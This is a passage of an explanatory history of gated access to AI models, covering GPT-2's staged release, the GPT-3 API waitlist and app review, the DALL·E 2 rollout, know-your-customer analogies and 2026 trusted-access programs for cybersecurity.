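# A history of identity verification and gated access in AI deployment

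## What does it mean to gate access to an AI model?

Gated access is the practice of making people or organizations meet a condition before they may use an AI model or one of its capabilities. The condition can be as simple as waiting in a queue or as demanding as a passport scan followed by an invitation. Before 2019, AI researchers usually published their models for anyone to use. In February of that year, OpenAI, the company that later made ChatGPT, announced a text generator called GPT-2 but withheld the full version. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) described this choice as unusual for the field. By 2026, OpenAI and its rival Anthropic were vetting security specialists before relaxing the restrictions on some of their models.

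### Weights and interfaces

A developer's ability to gate access to a model depends on where the model runs. A trained model is a large file of numbers, called weights, plus some code to run them. If the developer publishes that file (open weights), anyone with suitable hardware can run, copy and retrain the model. The developer can instead keep the file private and let customers send requests through an application programming interface (API). The model then runs on computers belonging to the developer or a cloud company, and customers receive only its answers.

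With an API, every request passes through machines controlled by the developer or a partner. The developer can refuse or record the request, link it to an account, close that account, and change the rules later. A developer that publishes the model's weights gives up these controls. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) observed in its report on open-weight models that a website can take a file down, but people who already have it can go on sharing it. OpenAI (2024) told the NTIA that it had worked with Microsoft to disrupt several state-backed hacking groups that were using its models. If those groups had held the weights, they could have run the models on their own hardware without contacting OpenAI. They could also have removed the safeguards, meaning the models' trained refusals and the filters around them.

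An API still gives the developer incomplete control. Users find phrasings that get around refusals ("jailbreaks"), and some retrain a model through the API. The developer also can't always see who is using the model or how. OpenAI warned in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it might limit its more permissive models for customers whose prompts it does not retain, and for those who come through third-party platforms, where it may not know who the user is.

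The political scientist's version of this distinction would be about who holds a veto; the standard name in AI governance is "structured access".

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) introduced the term "structured access" for a controlled interaction between a user and an AI system. It requires two sets of controls. Use controls determine who may use the system and for what, either through software or through procedures such as vetting. Modification and reproduction controls prevent the user from altering or rebuilding the system to get around the use controls.

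Shevlane argues that developers should keep the model file because they cannot safely share half of it. Microsoft researchers published a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the code that produces its text, because its answers were often offensive. Users could do nothing with it unless they found substitute code online, which let them use it fully. By this standard, OpenAI did not provide structured access to GPT-2, since it only chose which files to publish and when, but it did with GPT-3, the successor that approved customers used through an API.

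One objection to structured access is that it concentrates power in a few companies. Shevlane replied that a person who downloads a model gains the freedom to use it but no say over how others use it, and that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access. The strength of that reply depends on how good those outside rules are, and where none exist, the developer alone decides the terms of access.

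*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) replaced the choice between open and closed with six levels: fully closed, staged release, hosted access (such as a website), API access, downloadable, and fully open, which includes the training data. Developers can also choose whether to gate access at several of these levels. For example, a hosted chatbot may be open to everyone, while downloadable weights may be available only to approved academics. Solaiman considered gated downloads technically unreliable because researchers share files and the developer cannot see them do it, though gating still creates some barrier.

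### The kinds of gate

| Gate | What the developer checks | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Staged release | Signs of harm from a smaller or weaker version | Before publishing the next version |
| Waitlist | Often little beyond a request form | Before first use |
| Use-case review | What the customer plans to build, and for whom | Before the product goes live |
| Trusted testers | Expertise, reputation or a signed agreement | Before public release, or instead of it |
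| Identity verification | A government-issued document, often with a live selfie | Before unlocking an account or feature |
| Organization verification | Business records, or the ID of a responsible person | Before unlocking advanced models on an API account |
| Access tiers | Stronger evidence of identity and purpose at each level | On entry to each level |

Unlike other forms of gating, staged release requires nothing from the user. In use-case review, the provider evaluates the product built on the model. When it launched its API, OpenAI (2020) wanted to know how open-ended and how risky an application was and who its end users would be. It was most concerned about products that let people generate large amounts of text from any prompt.

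A Stanford report, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), suggested that a neutral board choose trusted testers, because outside auditors who get early access from the developer may fear losing it if they publish unflattering results.

Identity and organization checks can overlap. When OpenAI introduced its "Verified Organization" status in 2025, it asked for a person's government ID, and each ID could be used to verify only one organization every 90 days, according to *OpenAI introduces ID verification process for access to upcoming AI models* (Singh, 2025). By November 2026, OpenAI's help page *API Organization Verification* separated business verification (legal name, registration number, official documents) from identity verification (a physical ID and, on request, a selfie). Some products also require a separate approval, so passing verification does not guarantee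 access.

Access tiers combine several of these gates. *GPT-5.5-Cyber and Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026) describes four levels in OpenAI's cybersecurity program: no check for ordinary users, an identity check for individual defenders, a request through a company representative for organizations, and an invitation for the most permissive model.

### Four ways a gate might reduce misuse

Gating a model can give people time to prepare for its wider release. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) wrote that OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages for this reason. OpenAI could study the smaller models before publishing larger ones, while other researchers worked on countermeasures and the public got used to convincing machine-written text. Delay helps only if someone uses the time, and that time is limited. Solaiman and colleagues conceded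 that motivated outsiders could rebuild GPT-2 once OpenAI had described it.

A gate can also keep some people out. This reduces harm only if the check distinguishes likely abusers from everyone else and the people turned away lack an equally good alternative. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a study of AI access for cyber defenders, lists the alternatives: open models just behind the best ones, stolen models, and models that a hostile state builds for itself. Misuse that moves to one of these is called displacement, but the attacker may lose some time or quality in the move, so incomplete exclusion can still be useful.

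Traceability deters misuse by people who have been granted access, since their real names are on their accounts, and it gives investigators a place to start. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes giving access to the most capable systems only with identity checks, logs and the power to revoke access, so that every use has an accountable party. Traceability presumably does little to deter someone who uses a stolen account or whose own government will not prosecute.

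The remaining mechanism addresses dual use, where the same request can serve protection or attack. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code", which could come from the code's owner or from an attacker. An AI developer that applies the same safeguards to everyone must either refuse the owner or help the attacker. If it can vet users, it can relax the safeguards for those who pass and keep them strict for the rest.

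*Asymmetry by Design* turns this into a scale of three approaches. Developers promote low-risk capabilities to all defenders, manage access to medium-risk ones with stronger customer checks, and deny the riskiest by default to all but a select few defenders, because shutting out every defender would leave organizations exposed to attackers with similar tools. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of how models refuse dangerous biology questions, proposes a similar split in which models should refuse some material to everybody, limit some to verified scientists with institutional oversight, and leave the rest open to all.

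Vetting of this kind reduces misuse only if the public version ends up stricter than it would have been without the program. Otherwise, the program gives more people access to a more permissive model, and has to be justified by the good that defenders or scientists do with it.

### Other reasons to have a gate

One reason to gate access is limited computing capacity. Large models are expensive to run, and limits on each user's requests keep the servers from overloading, as Solaiman noted. Another reason is revenue. When OpenAI explained in 2020 why it chose an API over open weights, its first reason was that selling access would help pay for its work, and its third was that an API would let it respond to misuse.

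Publicity is a harder motive to establish because no company announces it. Howard reported that many academic language researchers saw the withholding of GPT-2 as a bid for media attention. Six months later, MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) still found opinion split over whether withholding it was a smart precaution or a stunt.

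Gating access also protects a developer from competitors. A rival can train its own model on the answers of a better one, a technique called distillation. Shevlane listed query quotas among the defences against this.

Law can also be a reason to gate access. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* attributes the company's occasional ID requests to "compliance and security measures" and the need to confirm that users are eligible for the service. In early 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers, a proposal that *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) discusses as a model for AI oversight.

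One gate can serve several of these purposes, so the information a developer requires from applicants is better evidence of why the gate was built than the fact that it exists. For example, a waitlist with no questions can ration servers, but it will not stop a spammer who is willing to wait.

### Know your customer

Discussions of AI access borrow the phrase "know your customer", or KYC, from banking, where it covers three kinds of work.

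Identification comes first. A bank collects details such as name and date of birth and verifies them. For a company, it must also identify the people behind it, including anyone who owns 25 percent or more, under the rule set out in FinCEN's *Information on Complying with the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Final Rule*. (FinCEN is the financial-crime office of the US Treasury.)

Due diligence means understanding what the customer wants the account for. The manual for US bank examiners, FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, calls for a bank to develop a risk profile of the customer, establish which transactions are normal for them, and then watch for activity that departs from those.

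Enhanced due diligence is extra scrutiny of riskier customers. A bank may ask where their money comes from, request financial statements and review their accounts more often.

In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, security practitioner Helton (2026) matched all three bank checks to Anthropic's vetting program for cybersecurity users: a verified identity on the account, automatic blocks on suspicious commands, and an added review for offensive security work. A developer that scans a customer's passport but never looks at how the customer uses the model has done only the identification step, the first part of what a bank must do. The Bank Secrecy Act requires US banks to carry out these checks and report suspicious activity to the government, whereas OpenAI adopted KYC in April 2026 as a criterion for its own cybersecurity program.

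Banking also shows how such rules fail. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed KYC for companies that rent out the computing power to train large models, and reviewed the banking precedent. Regulators left the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting requirements unenforced from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied until a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston. Customers then learned to split transactions to stay under the $10,000 reporting threshold, which is called structuring. Egan and Heim expected AI developers to try the same by dividing a large training project into smaller ones. The checks are also expensive. The paper cites an estimate of $40.7 billion for financial-crime compliance in the US in 2022.

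### Timeline, 2019 to December 2026

- February 2019: OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announces GPT-2 and the decision to withhold the full model.
- November 2019: OpenAI publishes the full GPT-2, ending the staged release.
- June 2020: OpenAI opens its API to approved customers in a private beta.
- November 2021: OpenAI drops the waitlist for its API.
- 2022: The weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, leak 12 days after its hosted release.
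- February 2023: Meta offers the weights of its LLaMA models to approved researchers; they leak within weeks.
- Early 2024: The US Department of Commerce proposes identity checks on foreign customers of cloud companies.
- July 2024: NTIA (2024) advises the US government to monitor open weights without restricting them.
- April 2025: OpenAI announces ID checks for organizations that want its most advanced models.
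- February 2026: OpenAI starts Trusted Access for Cyber, with identity checks for security work.
- April 2026: Anthropic limits its Mythos model to selected companies and opens its Cyber Verification Program.
- April 2026: OpenAI adds access tiers and a more permissive model, GPT-5.4-Cyber.
- June 2026: OpenAI requires stronger account security from individuals who use its most cyber-capable models.
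- November 2026: OpenAI's help pages list business and identity verification as separate checks.

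## Why did OpenAI hold back GPT-2 in 2019, and what did the delay show?

In 2019, AI researchers expected one another to share the software behind a paper as well as the paper itself, and OpenAI deliberately broke this custom with GPT-2. Researchers put their code on GitHub, a website for sharing software, and often released the trained weights too, so that others could check the results and build on them. OpenAI had released its first GPT model in 2018, and Google released BERT, another language model, later that year. In *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis based on 42 interviews with people in AI research, Shevlane argues that this custom led researchers to treat a new model as a piece of scientific knowledge, even when strangers could use it as a tool.

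### The decision of February 2019

OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on 40 gigabytes of internet text to predict the next word. Given an opening line, the model could continue for a page or more. About half of its attempts were reasonable on popular subjects such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, but it often did badly on technical subjects. OpenAI feared people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online, fill social media with abusive or fake posts, and automate spam and phishing. People could already do all of this by hand, so the worry was mostly that GPT-2 would make it cheaper.

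On 14 February 2019, OpenAI published a paper, code for generating text, and the smallest of four versions of GPT-2. It withheld the three larger versions and the training data.

OpenAI held back GPT-2 partly because it feared misuse. It also wanted to start changing how researchers publish. In 2018 its staff had helped write a report on malicious uses of AI, which raised the possibility of delaying some publications for security reasons. A senior member of OpenAI told Shevlane that GPT-2 was a chance to act on this idea early. This person thought that if researchers didn't start changing their habits while caution still looked like a joke, they wouldn't be ready a few years later when it was important. In January 2019 a Google team had named "generating realistic, long articles" as an exciting use of a related model, and OpenAI also wanted to shape the discussion before other labs did.

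OpenAI called the decision to withhold GPT-2 an experiment and wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It accepted that some researchers could rebuild the model from the paper, but it expected few groups to do so at first, which would leave some time for discussion.

### Four releases in nine months

OpenAI had no public plan for stages in February and promised only to return to the subject in six months. It adopted the term "staged release" in May, when it published a version with 355 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights), up from 124 million in February. It followed this with a 774-million version in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. (OpenAI's early posts gave the two smallest sizes as 117 and 345 million.)

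In deciding on the May release, OpenAI considered how easily people could get coherent text out of each model size, how much demand there was for good uses, what misuse it had seen, and how soon others would publish a similar model. It concluded that many actors could already train a model like the 355-million-parameter one. Whether others can train a similar model is a separate question from whether the model is safe, because competitors can catch up without anyone learning more about the harm.

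OpenAI also published about 250,000 text samples from each of the four sizes, including the two it was still withholding. This let anyone study the larger models' output and try to build detectors for it without being able to run the models.

Four research institutions got more than samples. As OpenAI described in August, the partners were studying both the 774-million version and the unreleased full model:

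- Cornell University studied how easily disinformation written by a language model takes people in.
- The Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism (CTEC) studied how terrorists and extremists could use GPT-2.
- The University of Oregon developed tests for bias in the model's output.
- The University of Texas at Austin studied whether detectors still work after someone retrains GPT-2 on specialized text, and whether a detector built for one model works on another.

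Some partners received the model under a non-commercial contract, while others could only generate text from it through a secure interface. The contract limited recipients to the agreed project and barred them from passing the model on. OpenAI published the contract in August for other organizations to copy. This was an early and very small trusted-tester gate for named institutions, and OpenAI judged it worth repeating, according to MIT Technology Review. In April, a member of OpenAI's policy team had warned a colleague that they were "nowhere near where we need to be" on the research needed to make good release decisions.

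### What the partners found

At Cornell, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain showed people news articles and asked whether they were credible. In one group, 72% found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. To imitate a disinformation operation, a person had generated the GPT-2 samples and picked which ones to show. The 72% therefore measures GPT-2 with a human editor. That is probably the more realistic threat, but the figure overstates what GPT-2 could do alone.

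Later in the year the Cornell team asked people to rate the credibility of text from three sizes of the model, out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI treated the small gain between the two largest versions as a reason to release the full model. That gain does support the decision, but the much larger one came with the 774-million version, which OpenAI had already published in August. Most of the measured increase in credibility was therefore available to anyone by November.

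CTEC tested misuse directly by fine-tuning GPT-2 (training it further on a small set of chosen texts) for four ideologies: white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism. The resulting models wrote propaganda for each. This established that an extremist group with some technical skill could do the same, but not that any group had. CTEC also found that automatic detectors performed poorly on the propaganda, though their results could still give an expert reasonable grounds for suspicion.

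Many researchers hoped to defend against misuse by detecting machine-written text, but detectors were not accurate enough. In August OpenAI estimated that a detector would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate to be useful in practice, while existing methods reached the low to mid 90s. By November its own detector caught about 95% of text from the full model. Text from larger models was harder to detect, and OpenAI expected that trend to continue.

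A detector that is 95% accurate can flag more human posts than machine-written ones when people write most of the text online, as they did in 2019. If 1% of a million posts are machine-written and the detector is right 95% of the time on both kinds, it catches 9,500 of the 10,000 machine-written posts but also flags 49,500 human ones. At 99.9% accuracy, the false alarms fall to 990. OpenAI concluded that platforms would have to combine detectors with human judgment and data about the account behind a post.

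### What OpenAI could see of misuse

In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had found some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no evidence that anyone had written code or instructions for doing so, and no actual cases.

These observations covered what people discussed or did in the open. OpenAI could not see private use, because people ran GPT-2 on their own computers. The text itself was weak evidence, since detectors missed some GPT-2 output and flagged some human writing. OpenAI might have noticed a spammer who boasted on a forum, but probably not a government propaganda office that used the model quietly. It acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat and that motivated actors could replicate such models anyway.

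So the finding is decent evidence that there was no crude, widely discussed wave of GPT-2 spam in 2019, but much weaker evidence that skilled or secretive users didn't misuse the model. For most of the period, it also concerned the smaller models, because people could download only those.

### The objections

Many academic researchers thought OpenAI was exaggerating. OpenAI had briefed some journalists before the announcement and let them try the model, while most researchers got only the smallest version, and several complained about this on Twitter. One joked that GPT-2 had beaten the previous best model by 0.8 on a standard test of predicting Wikipedia text, so now it was dangerous. The gain on that test was indeed small, from 18.3 to 17.48 (lower is better), but GPT-2 improved much more on some other tests. On LAMBADA, which requires a model to predict the last word of a passage, it improved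 the record from 99 to 8.6.

Shevlane argues that any lab that calls its model newly dangerous is also claiming a breakthrough, and that rivals will notice that claim before the warning. This makes it almost impossible for the lab to avoid accusations of hype, whatever its motives.

Other critics argued that withholding the model hindered defence. Rowan Zellers, a researcher at the University of Washington, told Shevlane that the biggest danger was *not* releasing it, because researchers could not prepare for a model they could not study. A member of OpenAI's policy team told Shevlane that AI researchers could help with detection but had no idea how someone trying to topple a government, for example, would use the model, and that disinformation experts were better placed to judge. Both seem right about their own part of the problem. But even a good detector helps only if websites run it and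 readers care about the result, as Zellers conceded.

The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, published an open letter urging the company to release GPT-2, *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, and a reply, *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*. The reply addressed the comparison with Photoshop, which had also made fakes possible. It argued that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth. Howard set out a case for release the day after the announcement, but did not claim to know whether OpenAI should have released the model.

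The most practical objection was that the delay was pointless because others would soon copy the model. An assistant professor at New York University told the press that one person with enough computing power could replicate it in a month or two.

### The copies

By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Several teams also trained models that year that were about as large as the full GPT-2 or larger, and they made different choices about what to publish.

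| Model | Month in 2019 | Parameters | What the public could download |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grover (University of Washington and Allen Institute for AI) | May | About 1.5 billion | Smaller versions and training code; the largest version from September |
| Connor Leahy's copy of GPT-2 | June | 1.5 billion | No full-size weights |
| Model from a Facebook and Harvard detection study | June | 1.4 billion | No weights |
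| Megatron (NVIDIA) | August | 8.3 billion | Training code only |
| OpenGPT-2 (two Brown University students) | August | 1.5 billion | Weights |
| CTRL (Salesforce) | September | 1.6 billion | Weights |
| GPT-2 (OpenAI) | November | 1.5 billion | Weights |

Zellers and colleagues built Grover to write fake news so that they could learn to detect it. People rated its propaganda as more trustworthy than propaganda by human writers. The team at first held back the largest version, partly to avoid offending people who agreed with OpenAI, but gave it to researchers who asked by email. Zellers vetted them by searching for their names on Google, a check that an impostor with a plausible name could have passed. The team also published detectors of every size, adapted from Grover.

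Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, spent about 200 hours building a copy of GPT-2 and announced in June that he would publish it unless someone changed his mind. OpenAI's policy head, Jack Clark, called him and explained the possible misuses in more detail than the company had in public, but Leahy was still inclined to publish. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the safety of very advanced AI, then argued that although GPT-2 itself would do little harm, the field needed a custom of letting developers take their time, and publishing would set a bad example. This argument persuaded Leahy not to publish. His copy later turned out to be much weaker than the original.

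The Brown students, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, went ahead and published the weights of their GPT-2 replication on 22 August 2019, two days after OpenAI released its 774-million-parameter version. On standard measures, their model was slightly worse than the full GPT-2 and better than the version OpenAI had just released. They used about $500,000 of free computing from Google on ten attempts, but the first attempt was the best, and Gokaslan thought a patient person could replicate the model for under $10,000.

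Google had also given Leahy his computing time, worth about $43,000. Gokaslan's explanation was that Google wanted people to train large models on its own chips, and GPT-2 was good advertising for them. Google also asked the students to release their model quietly. OpenAI had counted on the cost of training to limit the number of copies, but Google had covered that cost for two of the projects.

OpenAI's restrictions may have caused some of the copying. Zellers's group had asked for access and, by his account, OpenAI offered a demo of one of the smaller withheld versions, with no weights and no control over how the model generated text. The group decided it couldn't do its research that way and built its own model. The Brown students had also wanted to study GPT-2 but couldn't get it from OpenAI. A more generous access programme for researchers might have kept full-size copies off the internet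 for longer, but it would also have raised the risk that a partner would leak one.

Companies were more cooperative than students. Hugging Face, which makes language software, said it would not release a larger model until OpenAI did. AI21 Labs, an Israeli firm, published only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator, although it thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger of fake news. NVIDIA kept its weights private to avoid bad publicity, according to the senior OpenAI member. Salesforce, by contrast, published its model, CTRL, and argued that scientists could not be relied on to restrain themselves. CTRL let users choose a style of text, such as posts from a forum about conspiracy theories.

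### What the delay bought

Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success. He estimates that malicious actors had to wait about four to seven months to download a model similar to the full GPT-2. OpenAI withheld its own version for nearly nine months, but the last part of the delay achieved little because people could already get OpenGPT-2 and CTRL. The senior OpenAI member admitted that the spread of similar models contributed to the November release. OpenAI said it had also kept to its schedule to give other developers a complete example of a staged release.

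Without the delay, the Cornell and CTEC results would have come after the full model was public, if the research had been done at all. Solaiman, a researcher on the GPT-2 release, later wrote that serious research on social effects takes weeks, months and sometimes years. Nine months was enough to learn whether readers believed the text, but not to build a defence that worked. None of this shows that the delay prevented any misuse, because nobody can observe what would have happened if OpenAI had published everything in February.

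The effect on other companies may have lasted longer. In early 2020 Google trained a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters and Microsoft trained a language model with 17 billion, and neither company published the weights. Google cited safety and bias, and the OpenAI member attributed Microsoft's choice to concerns about generated text. Shevlane points out that a company's internal reviewers, lawyers and press officers can stop a release, while a university can rarely stop its researchers from releasing their work.

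People who worked on the GPT-2 release still disagree about what the delay showed. In a 2025 account of its approach to safety, OpenAI described GPT-2 as a case of outsized caution from a time when it expected human-level AI to arrive in a sudden leap. Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release, responded that none of the caution depended on a sudden leap, and that OpenAI had released the model step by step and shared what it learned (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). Interviews from the time mostly support him, as OpenAI's staff worried about elections, fake news and steady, rapid progress. But they were also rehearsing for more dangerous models, so the company's later description is partly true.

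By June 2024, anyone could train a model of GPT-2's class for about $20 and download much larger ones for free, according to *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024). Clark, who had moved to Anthropic by then, compared the episode to financial trading, where a person can be right about what will happen and still get the timing wrong.

OpenAI's more immediate problem was that a staged release ends with the weights in public, and that students could release a similar model before then. Its next model, GPT-3, was harder to copy because it took far more computing to train. This time OpenAI kept the weights private and put prospective users on a waitlist.

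## How did the waitlists of 2020 to 2023 work, and why were they dropped?

When OpenAI launched its API on 11 June 2020, developers had to get through a waitlist to use GPT-3 and then needed OpenAI's approval before offering a finished product to other people. OpenAI dropped the waitlist in November 2021 and the approval requirement about a year later. Both times, it said it had become better at catching misuse. That may well be true, but growth was also a good reason to open up, and OpenAI published few figures that would help outsiders judge how much each reason mattered.

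### Joining the GPT-3 beta

Applicants filled in a form about their background and reasons for wanting access, and OpenAI admitted them in batches, according to Educative's *Accessing the OpenAI API*, part of an online programming course. VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches an API to commercialize its research* reported that the beta was free for the first two months and that companies such as Reddit, Quizlet and Replika had tried the API before launch. By September, OpenAI had received tens of thousands of applications (OpenAI, 2020). That figure doesn't show how selective the waitlist was, because it doesn't include how many applicants got in.

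OpenAI said it was starting with a private beta because it could not anticipate everything people would do with the model. It kept the weights private to earn revenue and to be able to respond to misuse. Another reason was that large models were so expensive to run that only big companies could have made much use of the weights, whereas a small business could afford an API. This is a good argument for selling access through an API but a weaker one for withholding the weights, since OpenAI could have sold access and released the weights too.

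Computing capacity probably mattered too, although OpenAI did not mention it in its launch announcement. Packt's *Exploring GPT-3*, a chapter of a handbook for developers, says that reviewing products before launch helped OpenAI plan for the resources those products would need.

### Approval before launch

Getting into the beta let a developer experiment but not run a public service. According to Packt's *Going live*, an app counted as live once more than five people received output from the API, even if they were all colleagues or testers. Developers who went live without approval could lose their access without warning, perhaps permanently.

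To get approval, developers filled in a second form, which OpenAI has since retired. It asked for:

- a LinkedIn profile, a company name and a website, if the developer had them
- a description of the product in no more than five lines
- a video of each feature, up to two minutes long, that included at least one irrelevant or inappropriate input
- the longest text a user could enter and the longest the model could return
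- the intended users, and precautions such as content filters or a human check

Developers also applied for a usage quota, counted in tokens (the word fragments that language models process). A million tokens from the largest GPT-3 model cost about $60, so a quota of 10 million tokens capped spending at roughly $600. OpenAI aimed to reply within two business days with an approval, a refusal or more questions.

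OpenAI used the form to examine the product much more closely than the applicant. Anyone could enter a false employer, and OpenAI did not ask for an identity document. The video was harder to fake because it required a working product, and it showed the reviewer how that product handled a bad request.

OpenAI preferred narrow products, and considered an app safer if the developer restricted the topics, limited the length or had a person check the output. It cut off uses that involved harassment, deception, radicalization, spam or astroturfing (faking grassroots support). It could also refuse a developer who meant no harm if their product gave end users too much freedom. In February 2021 it clarified that it did not permit tools that generated tweets or Instagram posts, according to the changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026).

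That November OpenAI published a list of prohibited content that included hate, the promotion of self-harm, political campaigning and malware. The company also banned adult content because its system could not reliably distinguish harmful uses from acceptable ones, but it intended to permit some adult content as its filters improved.

### What OpenAI learned from its first users

OpenAI designed its rules around the misuse it expected, especially political disinformation. Earlier influence operations had paid people to write long misleading articles, so OpenAI capped the length of GPT-3's output. It then tested longer outputs with a few customers and found that the caps had little effect on how often people broke the rules. OpenAI came to think that short posts boosting misleading content could be the greater risk, according to its *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022).

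By March 2022 OpenAI had stopped "hundreds of actors" trying to misuse GPT-3. Some were promoting dubious medical products and others were role-playing racist fantasies. OpenAI's early risk assessments had focused more on influence operations than on either of these. The company admitted that it had been slow to act on some misuse because it had no clear policy on it.

It's hard to judge the waitlist from this number. Tens of thousands of developers were using GPT-3 by March 2021, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI makes GPT-3 generally available through its API*, but some of the people OpenAI stopped may have been end users of a developer's product, and others may have signed up after the waitlist ended. OpenAI also did not say how many people it had missed. The result on output length is more informative because OpenAI tested one of its own restrictions and reported that it had little effect.

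### Why OpenAI dropped both gates

OpenAI ended the waitlist on 18 November 2021 for developers in countries it supported. OpenAI (2021) attributed the change to its progress on safeguards. It had introduced models that followed instructions better, a version of the API that answered questions more truthfully, and a free content filter for developers. The waitlist was also easier to give up because OpenAI still reviewed products before launch. Developers could now experiment with GPT-3 without joining a waitlist, but they still needed permission to release products built on it to the public.

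OpenAI also had commercial reasons to open up. More than 300 apps used GPT-3 by March 2021, and in November Microsoft announced it would sell access to the same models. But Microsoft's service was by invitation only, so it put little immediate pressure on OpenAI to admit everyone. The evidence for a commercial motive is mostly the timing, and it isn't strong.

OpenAI ended the approval requirement in two steps, according to its changelog. From 25 October 2022, developers still had to submit their apps but no longer had to wait for an answer, and from 9 November they no longer had to register them. TechCrunch's *Addressing criticism, OpenAI will no longer use customer data* presented the end of the review as new on 1 March 2023, so OpenAI seems to have publicized the change months after making it.

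A spokesperson told TechCrunch that OpenAI had approved the "overwhelming majority" of apps and that its monitoring had improved significantly over the past year. The high approval rate doesn't by itself show that the review was unnecessary. Reviewers would approve most apps if few developers had bad intentions, but also if the review deterred the worst applicants or led others to add precautions before applying. To find out whether the review was useful, OpenAI would have had to compare violations by reviewed apps with violations by similar unreviewed apps, and it has published no such comparison.

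TechCrunch pointed out that automation would reduce the work of OpenAI's reviewers and let the company take on more apps. It also noted that OpenAI was under pressure to make a profit after Microsoft's multibillion-dollar investment. OpenAI did not give cost as a reason, but the spokesperson described the old system as one where developers "wait in a queue". On the same day, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said a major aim was to become "super friendly to developers".

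Under the new system, OpenAI monitored apps' traffic to find problematic ones, then investigated them. Unlike a review before launch, monitoring can't stop a harmful product before anyone uses it, but it can catch changes a developer makes after launch. Monitoring requires records to examine, and that same day OpenAI announced a standard data retention period of 30 days for API customers, with stricter options for those who needed them.

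From 20 November 2026, OpenAI's policies again require approval for national security, law enforcement and intelligence work, and for companies that resell direct access to its models.

### DALL·E 2 and its million invitations

DALL·E 2, an image generator that OpenAI previewed in April 2022, went from a few hundred users to open sign-up in under six months. Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022) reports that OpenAI had invited 23 outside researchers in February to look for flaws, and that one of their main recommendations was to start with trusted users only. OpenAI followed this advice and barred commercial use during the preview.

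| 2022 | Who could use DALL·E 2 | Rule on realistic faces |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April | About 400 people, including OpenAI staff | OpenAI asked users not to share them |
| May | Up to 1,000 more people a week from the waitlist | Still no sharing |
| June | More people from the waitlist | Users could share faces of people who do not exist |
| July | 1 million people invited over several weeks | No uploads of realistic faces and no likenesses of public figures |
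| September | Anyone who signed up in a supported country | Users could edit photos of real people |

Analytics India Magazine counted 200 employees, ten creatives, a few researchers and 165 "company friends" in the first group. The friends included board members, some Microsoft staff and personal friends. OpenAI (2022) later described the April group as 200 "artists, researchers, and trusted users", which is consistent with the magazine's count if OpenAI left out the employees. In that case, more than four-fifths of the outsiders were company friends, a less varied group than "trusted users" suggests. Because of their ties to the company, they were probably unlikely to make propaganda, but they could also tell OpenAI little about what strangers would try.

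Early users of DALL·E 2 had made more than 3 million images by 18 May 2022. Jang (2022), in *DALL·E 2 research preview update*, reported that OpenAI had flagged fewer than 0.05% of downloaded or publicly shared images as possible violations. Human reviewers confirmed about 30% of those, or fewer than 15 per 100,000 downloaded or shared images, and OpenAI closed the accounts responsible.

The Decoder's *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 may now generate faces* called this result "very positive", but described it as a share of all images generated. OpenAI's figure covered only images that users downloaded or shared, and it excluded any violations that the detection system missed. It also came from a small group who knew OpenAI was studying them. The figure is much better evidence for admitting another thousand people from the waitlist than for admitting a million.

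OpenAI nevertheless began inviting a million people on 20 July. At 1,000 a week, it would have admitted only about 9,000 in the nine weeks since Jang's update. Users could now sell their images, and they received free monthly credits and could buy more. OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022) credited the expansion to more accurate filters, blocks on real people's faces, and automated and human monitoring. OpenAI didn't publish a new violation rate then or when it dropped the waitlist in September.

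OpenAI loosened its rules on faces in the same way. In September it allowed people to edit photos of real faces, citing improvements to its safety system and requests from users. PetaPixel's *AI Image Generator DALL-E Now Allows Users to Edit Human Faces* (2022) reports that these users included a reconstructive surgeon who used DALL·E to help patients visualize their results. OpenAI gave no measurements that would let others check whether its safety system had improved.

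OpenAI had another reason to admit people slowly. Generating images took so much computing that officials feared the servers would "melt down" if too many people tried it at once, according to a July 2022 report carried by LAist, a Los Angeles news site. Exclusivity also created buzz, according to the report, but that doesn't establish that OpenAI kept the waitlist for publicity.

### Stable Diffusion made the waitlist easier to avoid

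By June 2022, people still waiting for DALL·E 2 could generate images with an outside developer's miniature version, as Tech Brew's *DALL-E 2 now has a million spots up for grabs* (2022) noted. But its images were crude, so someone who wanted a convincing fake still had a reason to want DALL·E 2.

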